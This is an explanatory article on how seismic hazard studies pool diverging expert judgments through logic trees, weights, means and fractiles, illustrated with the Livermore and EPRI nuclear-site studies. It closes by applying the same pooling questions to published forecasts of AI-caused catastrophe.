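The guidelines also allow the integrator to drop fixed weights. Suppose two experts draw different curves because one relies on evidence that the other thinks irrelevant. The integrator might decide that the evidence has little bearing on low values but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draw a combined curve that follows different experts in different ranges. The committee called this "weighing" as opposed to "weighting". It uses the experts' reasons, which averaging leaves out, but relies heavily on the integrator's judgment.

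The committee wanted one identifiable person or team to be responsible for the result, since earlier studies had spread responsibility too thinly. Zanetti and colleagues argue that this still leaves nobody answerable for the accuracy of the final number, which they call the "no one's model" problem. The proponents can say that their own models were their best estimates, and the integrator can say that the job was to represent the community, not to get the hazard right. This criticism seems fair, particularly of the 1997 wording, which compares the integrator to a pollster.

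### Criticism and later guidance

The National Research Council reviewed the committee's report and, in the review's closing chapter, *Summary and Conclusions*, praised the separation of roles and the ground-motion workshops. But the reviewers weren't sure that experts could assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue. They found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified, and suggested that an integrator's judgment might combine opinions at least as well as a formula.

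The reviewers also thought the split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty was sometimes ambiguous, and they doubted that it helped the people who use the results. The committee said it had learned from many earlier studies but cited only the Livermore and EPRI ones, even though the reviewers had asked for details.

The NRC has since revised the procedure based on experience. In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) gathered lessons from the first decade at three workshops and identified interaction among experts as essential. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), also called NUREG-2117, added practical instructions for the two highest levels, including three successive workshops on the available data, the alternative interpretations, and feedback on the first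 results.

The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), or NUREG-2213, is the version for new studies. It adds guidance on Levels 1 and 2 that earlier documents lacked, strengthens the framework for Level 3, and gives rules for deciding when an old study needs updating. The original guidelines concentrated on Level 4.

The 2018 guidelines also reword the target as the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations". Under the 1997 wording, integrators had a reason to include a popular model they thought was wrong, because part of the community believed it. Under the new wording, they have to defend each interpretation on technical grounds, so they have more reason to leave that model out and to keep a sound one that few people use. This fits better with treating weights as probabilities that models are right, though someone still has to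 judge what is defensible.

### What does a weight mean?

Analysts use the tree's weights as probabilities when they calculate the mean hazard. In the simplest interpretation, a weight of 0.4 is the probability that the characteristic model is true, and the mean hazard follows from the law of total probability. But every hazard model simplifies the earth, so none of them is exactly true, and their probabilities of being true could not sum to one.

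Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, avoids this problem by treating a weight as the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Exactly one of them must be the best, so the weights can sum to one even if all the models are false. Scherbaum and Kuehn similarly describe a weight as a degree of belief that the model "is the one that should be used" (quoted in Zanetti and colleagues).

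Treating each weight as the probability that a model is the best on the list makes sense of the weights but leaves a problem with the average. Under the law of total probability, the characteristic model's weight should multiply the chance of strong shaking given that this model is the best on the list, but the tree uses the chance given that it is exactly right. Suppose magnitude 7 earthquakes really occur every 250 years. The characteristic model, which assumes 200 years, is then the best of the four paths, but its hazard is still 25% too high. The average is reliable only if the best model is also close to the truth, so the paths have to cover the possibilities fairly densely.

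The way the analyst obtains the weights also matters. An expert may find it easier to grade each model than to state a probability, and the analyst can rescale the grades so that they add up to one. The rescaled grades look like probabilities but are not, which explains the subtitle of Scherbaum and Kuehn's 2011 paper, "Summing up to one is not enough". With later software, the expert compares a few models at a time, and the program calculates the weights that best fit the comparisons and measures how much the comparisons conflict with one another.

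Another approach treats the models as a sample. If several teams have modelled the same hazard, the spread of their results roughly shows how uncertain the science is, and a weight only sets how much each result counts. Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks. They also consider an "ensemble model", in which the analyst fits a smooth distribution to the models' results, allowing the true hazard to lie between them.

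Grandori and colleagues objected in 1998 that the results of several models are not a sample of a random variable. Their average and spread depend on which models the analyst chose to include. The objection is strongest when the models fall into two camps, because a smooth curve fitted to two clusters of results puts probability in the gap between them.

Grandori's alternative avoids weights. The analyst assumes that one model is true, uses it to generate 1,000 artificial earthquake catalogues as long as the real one, and checks how often each candidate model recovers the correct hazard to within a set margin. The analyst then repeats the test, assuming a different model is true. A model that does well even when it is false is a safer choice than one that does well only when it is true. The best choice can differ between the shaking expected once in 50 years and the shaking expected once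 in 475 years. The results still depend on which models the analyst is willing to assume true.

Analysts can also use Bayes' rule to update the weights with observations. Zanetti and colleagues point out that a few years of records contain mostly small earthquakes, so the method assumes that a model that forecasts small earthquakes well will also forecast large ones well. The characteristic camp rejects that assumption. The developers of the Italian national model published in 2021 set its weights using both statistical tests and a structured expert elicitation.

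Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the weights. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023), in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis*, propose combining two meanings of probability, one based on shared judgment among experts and the other on a physical tendency.

### Branches that overlap or leave gaps

Analysts may interpret the weights differently, but they generally agree that the branches at each node of a logic tree must exclude one another and together cover every case, according to the *logic trees* page in the manual for OpenQuake, a hazard-calculation program. In *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2008), Bommer and Scherbaum question whether trees meet this requirement in practice.

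Near-copies of a model can give it too much weight in the average. Suppose the analyst in the earlier example gives the two source models equal weight. The Gutenberg–Richter paths average 0.00023 and the characteristic model gives 0.001, so the mean hazard is 0.000615. The characteristic team then publishes a second version of its model with almost the same earthquake rate. If the analyst adds it as a third branch and weights all three equally, the mean hazard rises by 21%, to 0.000743, although nobody has learned anything new about the fault. Tukey made the same complaint about adding similar models to a statistical average.

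The analyst can partly fix this by putting both versions under one "characteristic" node of the tree and dividing that node's weight between them, so that the second version takes weight only from the first. This works when it is clear which models are variants of the same one. Ground-motion models are harder to group because teams often use the same earthquake records and equations in different ways, so two models may partly overlap.

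Zanetti and colleagues note that a tree with a few very different models has little overlap but may miss possibilities, while a long list covers more but is more likely to count some models twice. They also distinguish two standards for a complete tree. It should include every realistic value of a parameter such as b, but for models, an analyst can usually only include the plausible ones in the scientific literature. A tree can therefore meet this weaker standard for models and still omit the truth.

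Even two branches that seem opposite may not exclude each other. Budnitz and colleagues describe source models that follow the Gutenberg–Richter law for most magnitudes and add a spike of characteristic earthquakes. The law might also hold on some faults and fail on others. Suppose the site has two similar faults and the characteristic model has a weight of 40%. If the analyst makes one choice for both faults, there is a 40% chance that both are characteristic. If the analyst chooses separately for each fault, the chance is 16%. A reader can't tell from the mean hazard which assumption the analyst made, because the mean adds up the average contribution of each fault, which is the same either way.

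### One model with a range of adjustments

For ground motion, many analysts now avoid the list of rival models altogether. They choose one well-tested model, the backbone, and scale its predictions up and down to represent epistemic uncertainty. Gail Atkinson, Julian Bommer and Norman Abrahamson made the case for this "scaled backbone" approach in 2014. Budnitz and colleagues had described its basic form in 1997, using a model from EPRI:

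ln(shaking) = g(m, r) + correction + scatter

Here g(m, r) is the backbone model's prediction. The correction has a fixed but unknown value, so uncertainty about it is epistemic, while the scatter varies from one earthquake to the next.

At the example site, the backbone's median for a magnitude 7 earthquake is 0.18 g. Suppose the analyst thinks the correction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Three branches can stand in for that whole distribution, with the outer ones √3 standard deviations from the middle. With weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, they have the same mean and variance as the original distribution:

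| Adjustment | Weight | Median shaking | Chance of exceeding 0.3 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.68 | 1/6 | 0.11 g | 4% |
| None | 2/3 | 0.18 g | 20% |
| Multiply by 1.68 | 1/6 | 0.30 g | 51% |

The average chance of exceeding 0.3 g is 22%. The branches are now values of a single number, so they can't be near-copies of one another, and the analyst can see what range they cover. New data are also easy to use. Twelve independent shaking records from the region, with a scatter of 0.6, would reduce the standard deviation of the correction from 0.3 to 0.15.

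Formally, the backbone method turns structural disagreement into parameter uncertainty, because everyone now accepts one equation and disagrees only about a number in it. Whether the disagreement has really changed depends on what caused it. Suppose the ground-motion experts are in two equal camps, with medians of 0.13 g and 0.24 g. They put the chance of exceeding 0.3 g at 9% and 36% respectively, which average to 22.5%. The three-branch backbone with the same spread in the median gives 22.3%, so the mean hazard hardly changes. But the backbone puts two thirds of its weight on a median of 0.18 g, which neither camp holds.

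For ground motion, a compromise between models is often reasonable. The median depends partly on how quickly the crust absorbs seismic waves, which can take intermediate values, so experts who estimate 0.13 g and 0.24 g may both consider 0.18 g quite possible. Averaging their estimates is more like averaging two b-values than averaging a clear lake with a murky one.

However, a single scaling factor can't represent a dispute about the shape of the model. One camp may think that shaking close to a fault stops increasing once an earthquake is large enough, while the other thinks it keeps increasing. Multiplying every prediction by the same amount gives neither camp's view. The analyst has to notice the dispute first, then add an adjustment that varies with magnitude and distance.

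For shallow earthquakes in most of Europe, the 2020 European Seismic Hazard Model uses one model fitted to European records, to which Graeme Weatherill, Sreeram Reddy Kotha and Fabrice Cotton applied two adjustments. One covers regional differences in how strongly earthquakes of a given magnitude shake the ground, and the other covers differences in how quickly the shaking fades with distance. The ranges of these adjustments come largely from variation between regions in the records, rather than from the number of published models.

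The US national model takes its main set of ground-motion models for the central and eastern states from a project called NGA-East. The project's researchers started with about 20 published models and used them to generate many hypothetical ones. They arranged these on a map, with similar models close together, divided the map into 17 cells, and derived one representative model and weight for each cell. Nearly identical models fall in the same cell, which reduces double counting. The published models still influence how far the map extends, so an error they all share can remain.

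The backbone approach is harder to apply to source models, because it isn't obvious what lies halfway between two theories of how a fault breaks. The adjustable b-value for individual faults in the western US model is one attempt to do so. But a backbone normally gives most of the weight to the middle of the range, and preliminary evidence suggests this would not suit the northern San Andreas or Wasatch faults.

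## Should a hazard study report the mean or the whole spread?

Every path through a logic tree gives its own estimate of the hazard. Analysts can report only the mean hazard, or they can report fractiles. A fractile is the value below which a stated share of the total weight lies, so the 50th percentile is the median, and the 85th has 15% of the weight above it. When the models roughly agree, the mean is close to the median and the choice hardly matters. But at some American nuclear sites in the late 1980s, the choice changed the estimated shaking by a factor of three or more.

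### One expert out of five

The Livermore and EPRI studies covered many of the same sites but used their experts differently. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) explains that Livermore consulted 11 individual experts on where and how often earthquakes occur, and five on how strongly they shake the ground. Livermore then calculated the hazard for every pairing of an expert from the first group with one from the second. EPRI used six teams of geoscientists, rather than individuals, for the earthquake sources.

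The models of one Livermore ground-motion expert implied much higher hazards than those of the other four. Official documents call this expert AE5, for "attenuation expert 5" (attenuation is the weakening of shaking with distance). The Department of Energy compared the results with and without AE5 at its own sites. The table gives the peak acceleration, in g, that each study's curves put at a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in a year:

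| Site | Study | Median | Mean | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River | EPRI | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | Livermore with AE5 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| | Livermore without AE5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Portsmouth | EPRI | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| | Livermore with AE5 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| | Livermore without AE5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Oak Ridge | EPRI | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| | Livermore without AE5 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
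| Brookhaven | Livermore with AE5 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | Livermore without AE5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Princeton | Livermore with AE5 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

With AE5 included, the Livermore mean was above the 85th percentile at Savannah River, Portsmouth and Brookhaven. It was also above the 85th percentile at Oak Ridge for shaking with a 1 in 500 yearly chance (0.30 g against 0.24 g) and at Princeton for shaking with a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance (0.50 g against 0.48 g). EPRI's means were always below its 85th percentiles.

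AE5 was only part of the reason. Leaving this expert out cuts the Portsmouth mean by almost two thirds but the Savannah River mean by less than a quarter, to 0.20 g, still more than three times EPRI's figure. The Department of Energy noted that AE5's input mattered most at sites on rock, and Livermore had treated Portsmouth as a rock site and Savannah River as a soil site.

The medians were much closer. According to the Department of Energy, Livermore's median hazard at 0.2 g was typically 1.67 times EPRI's with AE5 included and 1.06 times without it, across the nuclear plants that both studies covered.

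### Why the mean follows the highest estimates

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. With equal weights, the mean is

(4 × 0.00001 + 0.001) ÷ 5 = 0.000208

or about 2 in 10,000. The fifth expert contributes 0.001 of the 0.00104 in the brackets, which is 96%. The median is still 1 in 100,000, about a twentieth of the mean. If the panel had nine experts at the low figure and one at the high figure, the mean would be about 1 in 9,000, and even the 85th percentile would be 1 in 100,000.

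The mean can also rise without an outlier, because hazard estimates often spread over several powers of ten and the highest ones dominate the sum. At 0.2 g, the Department of Energy found that the 85th percentile of the hazard was about 3.5 times the median in EPRI's study. In Livermore's it was 7.2 times the median without AE5 and 11.2 times with AE5. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, these ratios determine how far the mean is above the median:

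σ = ln(85th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.036

mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2)

| Study | 85th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.5 | 2.1 | 73rd |
| Livermore without AE5 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 83rd |
| Livermore with AE5 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 88th |

Combined with the typical ratios between the medians, these figures would make Livermore's mean about three times EPRI's without AE5 and about twelve times with AE5. Most of the gap would then come from the experts' uncertainty and their differences from one another, rather than from their central estimates. The real Livermore distributions probably had longer upper tails than the lognormal, since at several sites the mean was above the 85th percentile even without AE5.

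### What the Department of Energy told its sites to do

In December 1992 the Department of Energy approved *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (DOE-STD-1024-92), a standard for using the Livermore and EPRI studies. Its working group had concluded that sites should not use the mean curve from either study. At Savannah River, the Livermore mean depended heavily on estimates above about the 90th percentile, and the group doubted that estimates that high were realistic. The department acknowledged that this view was controversial. It also questioned the EPRI study, because a comparison with past earthquakes suggested that some teams had underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

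A site with results from both studies could keep using older estimates by a firm called TERA, or follow the procedure set out by the Department of Energy:

1. Take the median curve from each study, leaving AE5 out of Livermore's.
2. Read the peak acceleration from each curve at the required probability.
3. Take the geometric average of the two accelerations.
4. Multiply it by 1.80 for yearly probabilities of 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000, or by 1.65 for 1 in 5,000.

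For Savannah River at 1 in 5,000, the medians were 0.13 g from Livermore and 0.10 g from EPRI. Their geometric average is 0.114 g, and multiplying by 1.65 gives 0.19 g. Livermore's own mean was 0.52 g (with AE5), and EPRI's was 0.13 g.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to quantile averaging on a logarithmic scale. The multiplier was a "pseudo-mean" correction, meant to restore some of the uncertainty that the medians leave out. But it was the same at every site, so it made no extra allowance for sites where the experts disagreed sharply. The Department of Energy called the procedure a reasonable interim solution and expected later mean hazards to be lower than the procedure's values. For risk assessments of whole plants, the department recommended running the two studies separately and not relying on the absolute numbers. It cancelled the standard in October 2001.

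Other users also preferred the median. In Livermore's own study of the Princeton site, Jean Savy recommended the median for design. At 1 in 5,000, the median was 0.19 g, compared with a mean of 0.50 g.

A median is stable when one expert joins or leaves the panel, but it can still be wrong if the pooled studies share an error. Risk Engineering, Inc.'s *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991) pooled the EPRI and Livermore results with equal weights for a site near the New Madrid fault zone. For rock at 1 in 5,000, including AE5, the expert who disagreed, raised the pooled median only from 0.42 g to 0.43 g. But both studies had treated each earthquake as a single point, although a large one ruptures a long stretch of fault. An analysis that allowed for long ruptures put the median at 0.62 g.

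### How the gap narrowed

Livermore interviewed its experts again in 1992 and 1993. In the first study, they had filled out a questionnaire giving the a and b of the Gutenberg–Richter law in each zone, with a separate uncertainty for each parameter. Sobel explains that this produced unrealistically high rates for large earthquakes.

Suppose an expert gives a standard deviation of 0.3 for a and 0.1 for b. If the two errors are independent, the base-10 logarithm of the number of magnitude 7 earthquakes has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 7² × 0.1²) = 0.76. If that logarithm is normally distributed, the mean number of earthquakes is 4.7 times the median. But the errors should be correlated, because records of small earthquakes constrain the line at low magnitudes, so a steeper slope (b) requires a higher starting point (a). Budnitz and colleagues warn that getting this correlation wrong changes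 the mean hazard as well as the spread.

In the new interviews, Livermore showed the experts the historical record and asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at one small and one large magnitude. An expert unsure of the number of large earthquakes by about a factor of two (a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10 units) has a mean only 1.3 times the median. Replacing the first answer with this one cuts the mean by almost three quarters without changing the expert's best estimate.

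The real results followed this pattern. The experts' preferred values changed little, but their uncertainties shrank. The new earthquake rates alone reduced the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of about 5, and new ground-motion estimates reduced it by another factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. Overall, the means fell by a factor of 5 to 30, which brought them closer to EPRI's. The largest remaining differences were at soil sites and in areas with few earthquakes.

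AE5 had also changed models by then. The Department of Energy's working group used draft results from the new interviews to justify leaving AE5 out, since the multiplier calculated without AE5 matched the revised Savannah River mean better. This supports the decision somewhat, but the group was comparing the multiplier with a second round of expert judgment, not with recorded earthquakes.

In the foreword to the report by Budnitz and colleagues, the sponsors of the SSHAC guidelines warned that strict equal weighting can let a single outlier largely determine the estimated hazard. A 1998 trial of the guidelines at two nuclear sites, Watts Bar and Vogtle, found that discussing the data removed much of the experts' disagreement. Lawrence Livermore's *Comparison of the PSHA results* (2001) reports that the trial's mean hazard still differed from Livermore's revised one by a factor of about six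 for strong shaking. Using the same ground-motion model in both reduced the difference to a factor of about two. Most of the remaining difference came from a separate earthquake zone in eastern Tennessee that the trial had added.

Occupational Health & Safety's *Seismic Study to Aid Some Nuclear Plants' Hazard Reviews* (2012) describes a joint model of earthquake sources that replaced models from the 1980s in January 2012. EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC had spent four years on it.

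### Is the mean the hazard?

Better interviews narrowed the gap but did not settle what a study should report. In *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva describe two camps. In 2005, Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued that the mean hazard of a logic tree is the hazard, and Roger Musson argued that using fractiles throws away the probabilities. Norman Abrahamson, Julian Bommer and the developers of California's 2014 forecast preferred to describe the hazard by its fractiles.

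If the weights are probabilities, the mean is the probability that shaking will exceed the given level next year, and anyone who asks for that probability should get one number. The argument for reporting the whole spread is that each path gives an estimate of how often such shaking occurs in the long run. That frequency has one true but unknown value, and the fractiles show where it might lie.

Marzocchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two boys who own biased coins. Tim has two, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. Each boy is equally likely to be chosen, and then each of his coins is equally likely to be used, so the chance of heads is

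½ × (0.4 + 0.3)/2 + ½ × (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3 = 0.54

If someone picks a boy and a coin again before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if someone picks one coin at the start and keeps tossing it, the long-run share of heads will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, never 54%. Marzocchi and colleagues think earthquake hazard is like the second case, because the ground at a site does not switch between models from year to year. The mean of the logic tree will therefore almost never be the true frequency.

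They are right about the frequency, but a gambler who doesn't know which coin is in use should still bet on the first toss as if the chance of heads were 54%. If the same coin is used throughout and the first toss lands heads, the coin is now more likely to be one of Tom's, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 61%. If somebody picks a new coin for every toss, the chance stays at 54%. A person who has only the mean can make the first bet but can't tell how much to change it afterwards.

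### Decisions by expected loss

The case for the mean is strong when the decision depends on expected loss. Suppose damaging shaking would cost a plant's owner $1 billion, and the owner thinks each of the five experts in the earlier example is equally likely to be right. Four of the experts' estimates imply an expected loss of $10,000 a year and the fifth implies $1 million, for an average of $208,000. The mean hazard gives the same figure directly, while the median gives $10,000.

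If strengthening the plant would prevent the loss and cost $50,000 a year, the owner should do it. An owner who relied on the median would not, and would in effect be treating the fifth expert as certainly wrong. The median is also unstable, as it was for the flood camps. If two of the five experts held the high estimate, the median would still be 1 in 100,000, but if three did, it would be 1 in 1,000.

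Marzocchi and colleagues write that the mean is no more legitimate than the median or the mode as a summary of the spread. That is reasonable for describing what scientists think, but calculating an expected loss correctly requires the mean.

This defence works only if the weights are the owner's probabilities that each expert is right. AE5's equal weight came from a rule for combining the panel, and the Department of Energy plainly didn't believe that AE5 was as likely to be right as the others. If the owner gave the fifth expert a 2% chance of being right instead of 20%, the mean would fall to about 3 in 100,000 and the expected loss to about $30,000 a year, and the strengthening would no longer be worth its cost. An owner who saw only the mean would not know that the decision depended on one expert's credibility.

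Fractiles can also fail to show this. In the ten-expert example, the median and the 85th percentile are both 1 in 100,000, so a report giving only those two figures would hide the dissenting expert. A reader who saw that the mean was eleven times higher would at least know that something was pulling it up.

### Fitting a distribution to the branches

Marzocchi and colleagues want to keep the spread and make it more useful through ensemble modelling, which fits a smooth distribution to the results of the branches. For one level of shaking at one site, the analyst proceeds as follows:

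1. Collect each branch's probability of exceeding that level, and its weight.
2. Calculate the weighted mean M and variance V of those probabilities.
3. Fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with the same mean and variance. Its two parameters are α = M × k and β = (1 − M) × k, where k = M(1 − M)/V − 1.
4. Repeat for other levels of shaking, and join up the percentiles to form curves.

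They tried this on the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, using five models of earthquake rates and three of ground motion. The resulting 15 branches give only a coarse picture, since there is still about a 13% chance that the true value falls outside their range. The fitted curve passed a statistical test of fit in both cities, and it lets the analyst state any interval, such as the range with an 80% chance of containing the true hazard.

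The method is riskier when the branches fall into camps. For the five experts, the fitted Beta distribution has a median of about 4 in 100,000, which none of them gave. Marzocchi and colleagues found a real case in the 7,200 branch results for Redding, California, which were clearly bimodal. The Beta distribution fitted the Los Angeles results well but not the Redding ones.

Marzocchi and colleagues offer the analyst two options for a site where the models' results split into two peaks. If the models represent the real possibilities fairly, and new models would not be expected to fill the gap, the analyst should use a curve that keeps both peaks. If the models only explore two extremes, the analyst can keep the Beta distribution, which fills the gap. Marzocchi and colleagues admit that this choice is subjective. It depends on why the results split, which the analyst cannot tell from the 7,200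 numbers alone. The true value could well lie in the gap if the models differ over how fast a fault slips, but if they differ over how the fault breaks, both camps may consider every value in the gap impossible.

The width of the distribution is informative even when a decision requires only the mean. If two sites have the same mean hazard, the mean for the site with the wider spread is more likely to change a lot in the next study. Livermore's estimates had a very wide spread in 1989, and their means fell by a factor of 5 to 30 within four years.

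### Testing hazard estimates against recorded shaking

Marzocchi and colleagues also argue that researchers who test only the mean can reject a sound model. In the coin example, suppose the coin in use lands heads 70% of the time and gives 70 heads in 100 tosses. If the mean, 54%, were the forecast for the long-run frequency, 70 heads would be more than three standard deviations too many, and a statistician would reject the forecast. A test that used the whole list of coins would not reject the model, because the list includes the 70% coin.

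A defender of the mean could answer that this test misapplies it. The five coins together imply that 100 tosses will probably give about 30, 40, 70 or 80 heads, so 70 would not be surprising. But the tester needs the separate coins to work that out, so a study that published only the mean would leave out information needed for a fair test.

Strong shaking is so rare at any one site that testers must combine observations from many sites. Shaking with a 1 in 475 chance of occurring each year should occur at a given site about 0.06 times in 30 years. In *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, Mak and Schorlemmer therefore tested the four published versions of the maps by combining observations across California and, separately, across the central and eastern states. Their data included instrument records in California and macroseismic intensities,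 which grade shaking by its effects on people and buildings.

Combining sites could in principle settle a dispute like the one over AE5. Suppose the five experts' estimates applied to all 69 plants in the Livermore study, and that none of the plants had damaging shaking in 40 years, for a total of 2,760 years of observation. The fifth expert would have expected about 2.8 such events and given a 6% chance of seeing none, while the other four would have given a 97% chance of seeing none. Bayes' rule would cut the fifth expert's weight from 20% to 1.6%, and the mean hazard would fall from about 2 in 10,000 to 2.6 in 100,000.

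Neighbouring plants shake in the same earthquakes, so real records would provide less information than this. An analyst could update only if the study had kept each expert's estimates separate, because neither the mean nor a set of fractiles shows which expert predicted what.

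## What do pooled probabilities of AI catastrophe hide?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century vary even more than the Livermore experts' hazard curves. On one panel in 2023, the lowest final estimate was one in a million and the highest was 55%. No record of past events can show which is closer to the truth, so anyone who wants a single number usually uses a mean or a median.

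### Two groups of forecasters

The best-documented estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. Superforecasters are generalists with outstanding forecasting records, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are not a guide to current opinion.

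Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the medians for AI risk by 2100. Only about 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists.

| By 2100, AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |

In April and May 2023 the institute tried to find out why the groups disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. Over eight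 weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the other group spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

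### Averaging the two camps

The final medians, 20% and 0.12%, pool very differently depending on the rule and the weights:

| Weight on the concerned camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |

A commentator could quote anything from about 0.5% to 15% without misreporting any forecast. The equal-weight linear pool is half the concerned median and more than 80 times the sceptical one. One concerned participant did hold that pooled estimate, answering 10% at both the start and the end. Nobody ended on 1.7%, though one sceptic finished at 2%.

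In 2021, Jaime Sevilla argued for using the logarithmic pool in general, in the form of the geometric mean of odds, because an arithmetic average discards the information in extreme forecasts. Sevilla added that the geometric mean of odds is externally Bayesian and had done better on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The point about extreme forecasts applies strongly to AI risk. If the sceptics' median were 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would stay at about 10%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. If the sceptics had good evidence for the lower figure, it would have almost no effect on the linear pool.

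But it is doubtful that anyone can tell 0.12% from 0.0012% on this question. One sceptic reported "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes" and said they used very little logic in their final revision. Pooling all 22 final forecasts logarithmically gives 1.2%, and each extra zero from that one person would cut the result by a tenth. Another sceptic first entered a figure a thousand times too low by mistake, which would have reduced the logarithmic pool to 0.9% if nobody had corrected it. Neither change would have noticeably affected the linear pool of the same forecasts, which is about 12%.

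Rosenberg and colleagues use the geometric mean of odds to combine two opponents' probabilities for a nearer event, usually one whose outcome will be known by 2030, but not for the risk of catastrophe. They reason that probabilities behave more multiplicatively than additively. They add that the pooled probabilities of an event and its absence sum to one under this rule, but this is also true of the linear pool.

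A reader who thinks one of the two camps is right but can't tell which would put the probability of catastrophe at about 10%. To reach 1.7% by the same reasoning, the reader would have to give the concerned camp only an 8% chance of being right. That may be a sensible view, but someone who applied the logarithmic rule with equal weights would not know they had taken it.

### One number from 2,778 researchers

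The most widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that polls people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says it ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that headlines in January 2024 all announced that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

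The 5% was a median, and the question covered more than the headlines did. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, describes the figure as the probability of "extremely bad outcomes like human extinction". *Expert Opinion*, an online summary of the evidence, reports means between 9% and 19.4%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, so even the lowest mean is almost twice the median.

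A gap like that shows that some respondents gave high answers, but not whether they form a camp. Suppose 80 of 100 researchers answer 5% and the other 20 answer 25%. The median is 5% and the mean is 9%. A survey in which the answers tail off smoothly from 5%, with one respondent in twenty above 30%, can have the same median and mean.

### Newer panels and their wording

FRI now runs LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest from uncertainty within each expert's forecast. For the two flood camps, disagreement accounted for 94%. On the whole, LEAP's experts look less like rival camps than the hydrologists did, though its questions cover many subjects besides catastrophe.

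The newest catastrophe figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June 2026. The catastrophe is again the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time the institute specified how AI develops up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

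| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The gap in the last row is nearly the same as the one in 2022, when superforecasters gave 2.13% and AI experts gave 12% on almost the same question. The panels have different members, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that much of the old disagreement could have been about how fast AI would improve. A reader who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would average the last row to 6%. The average doesn't show that news about the speed of progress should change it a lot.

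Other recent surveys give much higher probabilities of catastrophe but define it more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* polled 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged 18 of these to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the survey counted at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, and that the figures are means. LEAP reports medians, and its threshold is more than 800 million deaths.

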